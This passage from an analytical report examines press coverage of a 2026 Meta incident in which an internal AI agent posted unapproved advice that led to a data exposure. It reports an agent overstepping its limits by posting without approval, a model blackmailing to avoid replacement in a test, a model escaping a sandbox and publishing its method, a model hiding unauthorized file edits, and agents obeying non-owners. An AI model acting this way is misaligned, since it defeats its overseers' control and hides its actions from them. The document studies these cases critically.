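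In Harvey's version, the post contains the sensitive material, so the exposure doesn't depend on anyone following advice. "The agent wasn't hacked. It just… acted," Harvey wrote, and concluded that Meta can't control its agents after deployment. The item, which began in a chatty newsletter called The Neuron, qualifies its summary with "apparently" but not its conclusion.

ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*, a much longer article for cybersecurity and legal evidence professionals, also leaves out the step in which an employee acted on the agent's advice. In its account, the content of the agent's answer "inadvertently opened access to vast volumes" of data, which engineers "who stumbled onto the post" could then see. Reading a forum post doesn't normally change anyone's permissions. A post could expose data by containing it or linking to it, and the article later refers to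 an agent that posts sensitive data to an internal forum, but neither mechanism matches the reported events. The article discloses that its writers had help from generative AI, though Harvey's item shows that the free text alone can mislead a reader in the same way.

SentiSense made the agent sound more like an intruder by writing that it "bypassed" authorization checks, the controls that decide who may open what. Engadget, The Decoder, Privacy Guides and ITPro, which all drew on Mann's full article, did not report a bypass. VentureBeat wrote that the agent had passed every identity check, which would mean it used access it already had rather than defeating a security control. SentiSense also contradicts itself, because its opening lines say that a Meta engineer caused the breach by trusting the agent's advice.

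Several sites changed who did what:

- Gadget Review removed the engineer's request. Its agent "spotted a forum post and took initiative", much as in Information Age's account.
- Intelligibberish's *Meta's Rogue AI Agent Granted Engineers Access to Systems They Shouldn't See* (2026) keeps both employees in the text, but in the headline the agent itself grants the access.
- My Privacy Blog moved the missing permission from the agent to the engineer. It says that an engineer summoned the agent to analyze the question and post a response "without asking permission first". The agent now does as it is told, and the engineer is the one who acted without approval.
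- Analytics Insight merged the two employees into one person, who had a technical problem and asked the agent for help. ComplexDiscovery did the same.

Knowles also merges the employees into a single engineer and describes the cause as "a routine query" to an internal agent, without mentioning the forum. This leaves out the one thing the agent did without approval, which was to post its answer there. If an engineer asks for advice and follows it, the agent has done what it was asked to do, but badly. ComplexDiscovery kept the forum and reported that the agent should have answered in private, so the agent still oversteps in its account.

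BitcoinWorld added details that only look precise. It wrote "approximately 120 minutes" instead of "almost two hours", and said the employee "inadvertently configured system permissions incorrectly", although nobody has published what the employee changed. It also quotes a Stanford researcher and a cybersecurity analyst, whose comments do not appear in the accounts by The Verge, Engadget or the other main outlets.

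Speak's *Meta AI Agent Leaks Internal Data in Security Incident* describes different events. In its account, an engineer asked an agent in early March to summarize a confidential design document, and the agent returned passages from unrelated internal wikis and notes on employees' performance. The engineer reported the problem, and Meta withdrew the agent's extra permissions. This account includes no forum post and no one following bad advice. Speak also quotes a Meta memo and reports that the leak involved no customer data, whereas Mann's article says that employees could reach user data.

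Speak's account could describe a separate incident that the main outlets missed. But Speak cites "internal Meta communications", as Mann did, and the document and memo it mentions don't appear in the accounts based on Mann's article. Speak's details should be left out of a reconstruction of the forum incident until another source confirms them.

### "Proprietary code, business strategies"

Later accounts added detail about the exposed material that may be true. The free text of The Information's report describes the material only as "sensitive company and user data". Among the dated accounts, BitcoinWorld wrote of "proprietary company information" on March 19, and *Meta Sev 1 AI Breach* (Chen, 2026) described "proprietary code and user data" on March 20. A SentiSense page with the same March 20 date in its web address listed "proprietary source code, business strategies, and user-related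 datasets", the earliest dated appearance of the full list in this coverage.

ComplexDiscovery gives almost the same list, as does FAUN.dev, a site for software developers. The rest of FAUN.dev's account is closer to the reported chain of events and describes a second engineer following the agent's instructions.

The list could have developed as each writer made "company data" a little more specific, which would fit the dates. Or it could come from the paywalled part of Mann's article, passed on by a subscriber. ComplexDiscovery attributes its description to The Information, "summarized by TechCrunch and others". The list's absence from the free paragraphs therefore doesn't show that anyone invented it.

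The summaries of the full article in Engadget, The Decoder and ITPro count against this, because none of them mentions source code or business strategies, and at least one would probably have included such a striking detail. Privacy Guides took the company's data to be data about its employees, which would be an unlikely reading of a passage about code and strategies. This is weak evidence at best, because short news items leave out a lot. A subscriber to The Information could settle this by reading the article.

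Either SentiSense and ComplexDiscovery share a source or one drew on the other, so they aren't independent accounts. Both cite a finding by the security company HiddenLayer that autonomous agents account for more than one in eight reported AI breaches, and both say that no user data was mishandled "externally".

Meta's quoted statement was that "no user data was mishandled", without the word "externally". Adding that word weakens the assurance, because it leaves open that employees mishandled data inside the company. ComplexDiscovery went on to infer that Meta had no duty to notify anyone of a breach. The German newsletter kiteworksgerman points out that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, any unauthorized access to personal data counts as a breach, whether it comes from inside or outside the company. However, companies don't have to report every breach, and neither publication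 knew whose data was involved or who had opened it.

### Early objections

Some people rejected the dramatic interpretation within days. Cohen, the security executive whom Knowles quoted on March 25, said "This wasn't some exotic AGI failure" and called the incident "a very simple pattern". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent didn't need privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output". Both executives have products to sell, but a scarier story would hardly have hurt a supplier of AI safety tools, which makes their restraint somewhat more credible.

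Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, criticized the coverage most directly. In *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, it wrote that social media and some websites had sensationalized the news as an AI "rebellion", whereas "more rigorous reports" had made clear from the outset that the incident was an operational failure. INCIBE did not name the websites. None of the sixteen headlines in the table says "rebellion", and BestHub's "Dark Turn" comes about as close as any.

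INCIBE was right on the substance, since no published fact about the incident suggests that the agent opposed anyone. But the reports don't divide clearly into rigorous and sensational ones. INCIBE listed The Information and The Verge among the outlets that reported the details of the case, and both had "rogue" in their headlines. "Rogue" is also milder than "rebellion", because it can mean "unauthorized".

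INCIBE's summary makes the "operational failure" label easier to defend than it should be. The summary describes an engineer who consults an agent on a company forum, receives incorrect instructions and follows them. This merges the two employees into one and omits the unapproved post, so the agent's only error is a bad answer. "Operational failure" still fits when the post is included, but part of the failure is then that the agent posted when it should have waited for approval.

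### How two databases recorded the incident

Researchers who count AI incidents often start from public databases, whose wording can stay in use after the news coverage ends. The title of the AI Incident Database's entry attributes the exposure to the agent's advice, and the description adds that an employee "reportedly followed" it. The word "rogue" appears on the page only in the headline of The Verge's article. That article was at first the only report attached to the entry, but in a later copy of the database the entry had two.

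The entry hedges almost every claim. It says the agent was "purportedly" similar to OpenClaw and the employee's action "allegedly" caused the incident, although Meta had confirmed that the incident happened and Clayton had made the comparison with OpenClaw. This is overcautious, but it doesn't mislead readers about what the agent did. The list of similar incidents is less useful because the site selects them by comparing text. For the forum post, it suggested Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, an Uber car killing a pedestrian, and a collection of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

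The OECD monitor's entry is shorter and less accurate. Its summary, labeled "AI generated", begins with "A rogue AI agent at Meta" and says the agent gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, "leading to" the exposure. It doesn't mention the employee. A second AI-generated passage, explaining why the event counts as an incident, refers to "Meta's OpenClaw" and describes agents attacking company systems and stealing data. Those attacks come from other cases in the same source article, but a quick reader could mistake them for part of the Meta incident. The OECD warns on the page that the information does not represent its official views.

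The OECD's database and the AI Incident Database both misdate the incident to March 18. A search of their own summaries for "rogue" would find only the OECD's entry, although both entries describe the same forum post.

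## What the word "rogue" left out

The reported facts fit the weakest sense of "rogue", because the agent posted without the approval it needed. They don't show whether it also defied an instruction, and nothing in them suggests it worked against Meta. Calling the agent rogue also doesn't explain how one wrong answer on a forum could expose sensitive data to other staff.

### The agent's conduct and the three senses

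The Information reported, based on internal communications, that the agent posted without the engineer's approval, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident. That is enough to call the agent "rogue" in the weakest sense of the word.

A Slashdot reader challenged the label with an imaginary employee named Bob, who gives inaccurate advice in a public post instead of a private reply. Somebody acts on it and causes a security incident. The reader argued that nobody would say Bob "went rogue", only that the company had too few controls against human error. The comparison isn't quite fair to the headline writers, because Bob can presumably post whenever he likes, but the agent needed approval. A closer comparison is an assistant who publishes a draft before the boss has seen it. Most people would call that overstepping, and some might call it going rogue.

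The stronger sense of "rogue" requires an instruction for the agent to defy, and nobody has reported one. The Verge wrote that the reply was only for the person who had requested it, but this may describe what the engineer expected, not what the engineer typed. If the engineer wrote "show me first", or if Meta had built a similar instruction into the tool, the agent defied it. If neither gave any instruction about posting, the agent did something nobody had requested or forbidden. The engineer's prompt and the tool's settings would show which happened, but Meta has published neither.

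Calling the agent rogue in the strongest sense would require some sign that it was pursuing a goal against its operators' control, such as hiding what it had done or resisting attempts to stop it. No account mentions anything like this. The post was labeled as AI-written, so its origin wasn't hidden, though the tool probably added the label automatically. The bad advice is also weak evidence of a plan to open the data, since language models often give wrong technical answers without one and no account says the agent used the access afterwards.

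### Six safeguards

Lawyers often test whether an act or omission caused harm by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" that act or omission. The table applies this test to six safeguards that could have interrupted the events in March.

| Safeguard | Effect if it had worked | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| No permission for the agent to post | No exposure, unless the engineer passed the answer on | Missing, since the post went through |
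| An approval step | No exposure, if the engineer caught the mistake or kept the answer private | Nobody approved the post; whether the tool had such a step is unknown |
| Correct advice | No exposure | Missing |
| A check by the employee who followed the advice | No exposure, if the check revealed the mistake | Missing or inadequate, according to Meta |
| A second reviewer for access changes | Probably no exposure | Unknown |
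| Faster detection | A shorter exposure | Unknown how long detection took |

Any one of the first five could have been enough, so the test identifies several causes but doesn't rank them. Most headlines focused on the agent's conduct, while Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, emphasized the check that the employee didn't make.

Removing the agent's permission to post would have been more reliable than an approval step, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, as the company noted, so the figure doesn't measure how often users miss mistakes, but it does suggest that clicking "approve" can become a habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identified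 this habit, known as approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Microsoft, according to the same document, argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how software developers work with coding agents, similarly recommends that low-risk actions go ahead automatically, risky ones require approval, and some be forbidden. But a reply on an internal forum looks low-risk, because it changes no code and its author can usually delete it. A system built on this advice might have let the agent post without asking anybody.

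Even an attentive engineer would have had to recognize that the answer was wrong. This engineer had asked an agent to analyze the question, perhaps because the answer wasn't obvious.

Correct advice would have prevented the exposure, but a company can't count on always getting it. OpenAI tells business customers that authorization controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Whether an agent is rogue or mistaken makes little difference to someone designing those controls.

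If the employee changed a permission, and Meta had required another engineer to approve such changes, that engineer could have noticed that this one opened sensitive data, regardless of who wrote the advice. Clayton argued that a human could have posted the same bad advice. If that's right, a colleague's mistake could have exposed the same data, and the weakness didn't depend on AI. One Slashdot reader thought people were ignoring this problem and called it "a pretty serious issue" that an employee could gain access they weren't supposed to have by following some instructions.

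Still, nobody has reported that a second reviewer was missing. A reviewer may have approved the change without seeing the problem, or the employee may have done something that didn't look like an access change, such as copying data elsewhere. The "additional issues" that Engadget found in accounts of Meta's internal report could include weak review, but this is a guess.

Faster detection would only have limited the damage. Fewer people could have come across the data in two minutes, but even that much unauthorized access would have been an exposure.

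### Would the employee have checked?

Clayton faulted the engineer who acted on the advice for not doing "other checks", but research suggests that a company shouldn't rely on employees to do them.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, and could then change their answers. The researchers controlled whether the model argued for the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

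A warning didn't prevent this. The instructions in the first experiment told the student participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. One group saw the model get four questions in a row wrong, with the correct answer shown each time, but it still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth. The researchers had picked a question that each participant was unsure about, so chance alone would have produced about 40%.

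The fourth experiment bears on Clayton's comparison with a human. Participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, so the same bad advice might have been less convincing from a colleague. However, the human advisers were other participants, and a Meta engineer may know which colleagues to trust. The models also had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, and they could argue back. Meta's agent reportedly posted a single answer, which is closer to the fixed hints that Jones and colleagues also tested and found less persuasive.

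AI advice can influence people who haven't asked for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated movie. Participants could always decline to answer, and the AI's suggestions were almost always wrong. In the last experiment, where the suggestion appeared automatically, participants declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% when they saw no suggestion. Paying 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised that rate from 1% to only 7%.

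In an earlier experiment in the series, people with access to the AI were much more confident than those without it (76 against 30, on average), but they answered correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 28%. An engineer changing a company system has more at stake than the experiments' 10 cents, and should know the subject better than most people know turtles in films. But the employee who asked the question also didn't know the answer, and the agent supplied one.

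Expertise helps somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected its wrong advice only 35% to 44% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented it. Richer presentations didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad.

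People sometimes trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that could ask an AI for help with quiz questions. The teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, while wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer. These results are reassuring about people who already know the answer, but they may not apply to the employee at Meta, who had posted a question.

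Meta's other defense was the disclaimer in the footer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI systems that organizations provide, including employers' own tools. General warnings about errors had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. In one study, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change whether medical students took the model's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited. By Clayton's account, Meta's footer showed that a bot had written the post, and nobody has reported that it warned about any particular kind of error. It probably did little to make the employee check the answer.

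### VentureBeat's confused deputy

VentureBeat focused on identity checks, the controls that establish who is making a request and what they may do. In its account, Meta's systems accepted the agent's requests because it had valid credentials. Nothing checked, it said, whether those requests matched what the agent's user wanted. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. VentureBeat defined a confused deputy as a trusted program with high privileges that someone tricks into misusing its authority. For example, a backup program may have permission to read every file in a company, and an employee without that permission might get it to copy a confidential file.

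VentureBeat listed four gaps that make such failures possible. Only the third clearly matches the published facts about Meta:

- **No inventory of running agents.** The agent was Meta's own in-house tool, and nobody has reported that the company had lost track of it.
- **Credentials that never expire.** Nothing is public about how long the agent's credentials lasted. Temporary ones would also have allowed the post if they were valid at the time.
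- **No check on intent after the system accepts the credentials.** This fits, because the forum published a reply that the engineer hadn't approved.
- **Agents that delegate to other agents without verifying them.** The main accounts of the incident involve only one agent.

A bigger problem with the argument is that the agent isn't reported to have touched the exposed data or the controls around it; an employee did that. A check on the agent's intent could have stopped the post, but it wouldn't have affected what the employee did with the answer once it was on the forum. The employee was arguably closer to being the confused deputy, since they apparently had the authority to make the change and, on bad advice, used it in a way nobody intended. There is no evidence that anyone set out to trick the employee or the agent.

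VentureBeat was also more certain than its evidence allowed. It acknowledged that there was no forensic account and introduced its argument with "the available evidence suggests", but it stated as fact that the agent held valid credentials "the entire time" and passed every identity check. The post shows only that the agent passed the forum's check.

The article also has a broader definition, which covers any case in which an agent with valid access does something its operator didn't authorize. The forum post fits this definition, but so does anything "rogue" in the weakest sense. The definition is useful mainly because it directs attention to what an agent may do after it logs in.

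VentureBeat mainly recommends products. Its table of controls, published just before the large security conference RSAC, has a column headed "Who Ships It Now" that names CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Cisco. The gaps can be real despite the commercial interest. In a survey of 235 security chiefs by Saviynt, which sells identity software, 47% had seen AI agents behave in unintended or unauthorized ways. But VentureBeat conceded that no vendor could fully check whether an instruction matched legitimate intent, which is the gap that best fits the Meta incident. It also gave some advice that doesn't require a new product, such as testing whether a server gives every agent the same access regardless of who started the request.

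### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Less than five months before the incident, on October 31, 2025, Meta published its own guidance on making agents safer. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an agent will read, such as an email. The rule allows an agent to have at most two of these properties in a single session:

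- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

To steal private email, an attacker needs all three: the malicious instructions must reach the agent (A), and the agent must be able to read the email (B) and send it out (C). Removing any one of these stops the theft. Meta says that if a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person must approve its actions unless there is another reliable way to validate them.

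For an agent that can read and post on an internal forum, posting probably counts as C, since a new post changes the forum. But Meta's email example treats an agent that can write only to trusted recipients as lacking C, and the forum's readers, who all work for the company, might count as trusted too.

Whether the agent processed untrustworthy inputs (A) depends on how far Meta trusts what employees write. Meta suggests filtering an agent's inputs by author, so a colleague's question might count as trustworthy. But colleagues also paste in error messages and text from outside the company. It is unknown whether the agent had access to sensitive data (B). Clayton said it ran in a "secure development environment", which could mean it had none.

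If the forum was untrustworthy and the agent could reach sensitive systems, the agent had all three properties, and posting required approval or an equivalent check. If either condition was false, the agent had at most two, and the rule allowed it to post without approval, so the unapproved post doesn't prove that Meta broke its own rule. The rule also permits much more than forum posts. In one of Meta's hypothetical examples, an internal coding agent runs code across company infrastructure with as little human intervention as possible, and it complies because it reads only trusted material.

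The rule might not have prevented the March incident. Nobody has reported a prompt injection, and Meta wrote that following the rule wasn't enough to protect against "agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges" and several other threats. Meta also classed misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, but in March an agent's inaccurate response led to a SEV1, apparently without any attacker.

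### The case for the label and the case against it

The case for "rogue" is that, as far as anyone has reported, an unapproved act by Meta's software started the chain of events. In a statement, Clayton played down that act and emphasized an engineer who should have "known better". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much responsibility for an automated system's failure. Readers of a "rogue agent" headline at least learn that Meta's software did something it shouldn't have.

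The case against the label is that it can shift blame from a company to its software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Slashdot readers suspected the same, and one imagined a manager who says "Rogue AI did it" because they can't admit they don't understand the system. Meta didn't use this excuse in the statements The Verge published. In them, Clayton defended the agent and blamed a person.

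Some experimental evidence suggests that wording matters, but it is weak. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a short story about a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in the hospital and killed one. In one version the AI "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other the AI "generated" the recommendation. They concluded that students who read the first version held the company less responsible. However, the average ratings of the company's responsibility were 72 out of 100 in the first version and 69 in the second, a small difference in the opposite direction. The reported effect appeared only in a statistical model that also accounted for the students' experience with AI.

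A 2020 study, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested this more directly and found that people held an AI more responsible for a picture when the description presented the AI as an artist rather than a tool. Neither study tested the word "rogue".

Leaving out the employee may matter more than using the word "rogue". Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to rate blame in stories about hacked bank accounts. In one story, a user told an AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. When the AI instead told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, they rated the person's blame at about 87 and the AI's at 57.

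The March incident is closer to the second story, because the agent gave advice and an employee carried it out. Headlines that omitted the employee made the incident look more like the first. The parallel is loose, since hacking a bank is a deliberate crime and the Meta employee apparently made an honest mistake. But it suggests that readers who knew about the employee would have blamed the agent less.

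They might then have blamed the employee too much. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the story also said that the company that developed the AI had skipped or ignored safety tests. Participants then blamed the user less, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A report that described Meta's part in the incident might have been fairer to the employee without excusing the agent.

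Blaming the AI doesn't necessarily protect the people around it either. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's files. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

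In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company that had deployed it. Removing one party raises everyone else's percentage, which explains some of the shift. After the researchers corrected for this, the user or victim still received extra blame in 27% of the responses. Meta's case isn't a lawsuit, but readers can't usefully blame software, so the people most likely to be blamed instead are the engineer who used the agent and the employee who followed its advice.

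"Rogue" fairly describes the unapproved post, but it doesn't explain the exposure. Meta ran a tool that could post to its forum, and following one wrong answer was enough to open sensitive data on Meta's systems to staff who shouldn't have had it. Most headlines blamed the agent and Clayton blamed an engineer, so Meta's choices about permissions and access got less attention than either.

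## The incident on OAN's "Fine Point" in April 2026

About a month after the first reports of the Meta incident, Chanel Rion said on her One America News talk show, "Fine Point", that the agent had "independently posted sensitive company and user data". According to the published accounts, the agent had posted technical advice, and the data became accessible only after an employee followed that advice.

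One America News (OAN) is a far-right cable channel in San Diego that strongly supports Donald Trump. Rion joined in 2019, was its chief White House correspondent for more than three years, and backed Trump's false claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In 2019 the company put the channel's audience at 150,000 to 500,000 people, while the ratings firm Nielsen estimated about 14,000. DirecTV and Verizon both dropped the channel in 2022, and Spectrum began carrying it nationwide in 2025.

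Rion's guest was Wynton Hall, who wrote the book *Code Red* and was social media director of the right-wing news site Breitbart. Breitbart published a partial transcript on April 17, 2026, so the segment aired that day or earlier. The site was covering its own employee and chose which passages to print, and Rion or Hall may have qualified their claims in the parts it left out.

### Rion's account

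Rion said that the episode lasted nearly two hours, the same figure that The Verge and The Decoder gave. That is how long staff could reach the data, not how long a post stayed on the forum. Rion also used the word "rogue", but The Information had used it in a headline a month earlier.

The word "independently" is partly right. The agent posted its answer without approval, but an engineer had chosen its task, and it had no reported part in what happened afterward.

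Rion's claim that the agent posted the data is wrong, going by everything published about the incident. Clayton, the Meta spokesperson, and Mann, who broke the story, both described the post as an answer to a question, though only Clayton had an interest in making the agent look harmless. Meta's statement that "no user data was mishandled" would also be very hard to defend if its software had published user data on a company forum.

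The mistake could mislead viewers about what went wrong and what would have prevented it. An agent can post sensitive data only if it can read that data, so in Rion's version Meta gave the agent too much access. Nobody has reported that the forum agent could read any of the exposed material. Some companies scan outgoing messages for customer records and other confidential text. Such a scan might have stopped the post Rion described, but it would probably have let the real one through, since technical advice doesn't look confidential.

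Rion also leaves out the employee who followed the advice, so viewers wouldn't know to ask why one person's change was enough to expose the data, or whether that person should have checked the advice first.

The error predates the OAN broadcast. On March 19, Harvey wrote in eWeek that the agent posted an "analysis of company and user data". *Meta Struggles With Rogue AI Agents*, published the same day in the business newsletter Memorandum, said that "Meta's rogue AI agent exposed sensitive company & user data". "Exposed" is vague enough to be defensible, but a reader who also knows that the agent posted something on a forum could easily conclude that it posted the data.

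Rion's phrase "sensitive company and user data" also appears in the free part of Mann's article, but Rion used "posted" where Mann used "exposure". This suggests that the phrase came from The Information, directly or through other outlets. Rion may have changed the wording or repeated somebody else's change.

Even obscure sites such as BestHub had published the events in the correct order, including the second engineer acting on the agent's reply. BestHub did wrongly call the agent OpenClaw, and it gave no source for its claim that "thousands of engineers" gained access.

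### Hall's reply

Hall described AI agents as "text to action", which is a reasonable short description. The difference from a chatbot matters for safety. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools. This had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but it didn't reliably carry over when the model could act. Adding descriptions of tools to the training exercises substantially reduced misconduct in tests, even though the exercises didn't require the model to use the tools.

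However, the Meta incident is an imperfect example of "text to action". The agent's only action in response to the instruction was to post more text, and a person took the action that opened access to the data. A chatbot could have given the engineer the same wrong answer to paste into the forum, though the engineer might have read it before posting.

Hall also said that no human intervened. This fits the published accounts if it means that nobody approved the post or stopped it beforehand. It is wrong as a description of the whole incident, because an engineer started the agent and an employee followed its advice. Hall's statement reinforced Rion's mistaken claim that the agent published the data itself, because "no human intervened" sounds like a natural summary of that version.

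Hall then compared the incident to a case in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. The blackmail occurred in a test described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model and its safety testing. Testers made the model an assistant at a fictional company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the new system shared its values. The testers, not the model, had invented the affair, and the scenario left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Hall also mentioned a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain a program, but the blackmail scenario had no sandbox escape. That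 detail probably came from the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published on April 7, 2026, ten days before Breitbart's transcript. In a test described there, a simulated user told the model to try to escape.

The blackmail result is real evidence about AI models, but we can learn little from it about Meta's agent. *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's fuller account of the research, describes tests of 16 models from several developers. The models misbehaved when they faced replacement or when their assigned goal conflicted with the plans of the company deploying them. When the researchers removed both pressures, none of them misbehaved. Nobody has reported that either pressure existed at Meta, where an engineer had asked for help with a technical question.

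One of the 16 was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which didn't blackmail anyone in the main version of the test. After a small addition to the prompt, it did so 12% of the time. The model that powered the forum agent is unknown, so even this result may have no connection to the incident.

The blackmail finding was also almost a year old when Hall cited it. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successors. In one experiment, training on examples of a model resisting temptation cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

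They attribute the original behavior to Claude treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as it expected an AI in such a story to act. It had probably learned this from science fiction. In support, they found that training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. If they are right, the test is better evidence of how a model behaves when a situation resembles a thriller than of how it handles a routine forum question.

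### The risk that Hall was right about

Hall moved from the Meta case to wider security risks. One incident can't show how common such risks are, and the blackmail test adds little evidence. But Hall was right that agents sometimes take actions nobody approved, and better evidence of this was available when the segment aired.

In the same Mythos system card, Anthropic wrote that an earlier version of the model was preparing code-related material for an employee when it posted the material on a public GitHub page, against the employee's intent. At Meta, too, an agent working for one person published something that others could see, but in Anthropic's case the post itself contained the internal material. Rion's description of an agent that publishes company information fits this incident much better than Meta's, except that Anthropic mentioned no user data.

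In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. This behavior is closer to the stronger sense of "rogue", in which an agent defies an instruction, than anything reported about the forum agent.

The sandbox test also included an unapproved action, which came after the escape. The simulated user had told the model to get out and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access and sent the message, which reached the researcher as an unexpected email during lunch in a park. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. A summary that mentions only the escape makes a requested action sound like rebellion and omits the unrequested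 posts.

The model also did not fully escape. The computer in the test was separate from the system that ran the model, and Anthropic wrote that the model had not shown it could reach its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would need those weights to operate independently of Anthropic.

Anthropic concluded that the model's actions were attempts to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means, "rather than attempts to achieve any unrelated hidden goal". Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it was judging its own product, but it also disclosed that the model had sometimes hidden its actions. In one case, the model found a way to edit files without permission, then kept the changes out of the project's history. Such concealment occurred in less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and Anthropic reported no clear cases in the final version.

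These incidents also surprised Anthropic. When it first gave employees the earlier versions, it didn't know how much risk they posed, because its automated tests couldn't easily imitate long sessions on networked computers. The incidents support Hall's broader concern better than the blackmail test does, because they show that a company can test an agent extensively and still learn about some of its failures only after employees start using it for real work.

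The problem affects more than one company's models. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, describes agents that obeyed people other than their owners and so gave them access they shouldn't have had. One agent was trying to protect confidential information but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. Like Meta's agent, it did something out of proportion to the problem, and the case study includes no sign of a hidden goal.

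Since the broadcast, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has described four more kinds of failure in leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Case studies like these show that a behavior is possible, but not how often an ordinary company should expect it.

### Other political uses of the story

Rion and Hall used the Meta incident as a warning about AI agents in general. Harvey had already used it in the March 19 article to argue for new rules. Harvey complained that society seemed to lack a body that could decide what AI should be allowed to do, then welcomed a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as "signs of life". The draft, called the "Trump America AI Act", would write a December 2025 executive order into law and replace state AI laws with a single national standard.

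Harvey didn't explain how the bill would have applied to Meta's forum agent. A national standard could require companies to limit what their internal agents may do, or it could remove state rules without putting much in their place. The incident alone doesn't show which level of government should regulate AI. It also makes a weaker case for new rules once readers know that a person opened the data by following bad advice, which is partly an ordinary access control problem.

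Other writers used the deletion of Summer Yue's emails to make political arguments. An opinion piece summarized in AllMind's *Rogue AI is already here* cited three incidents in three weeks: a "Meta AI" that deleted an employee's emails against orders, the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, and a Chinese AI that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The piece called for a global shutdown of advanced AI chips or strict controls on them.

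The agent was OpenClaw, but AllMind's summary calls it a "Meta AI". The summary appears to be machine-written, so the wording may not be the original writer's. A reader who had seen "Meta AI" there and "rogue AI agent at Meta" in the March headlines could easily take the two incidents for one, or assume that the same software had failed twice.

Later in 2026, some of the argument in Congress turned to more dramatic cases. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to argue for an AI kill switch. A kill switch can stop an agent that is still running, so it might have saved some of Yue's email. It would have done little about the forum incident unless somebody had used it before the agent posted its answer. After that, the danger came from the answer itself, which any employee could read and follow.

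## How later incidents in 2026 changed the comparison

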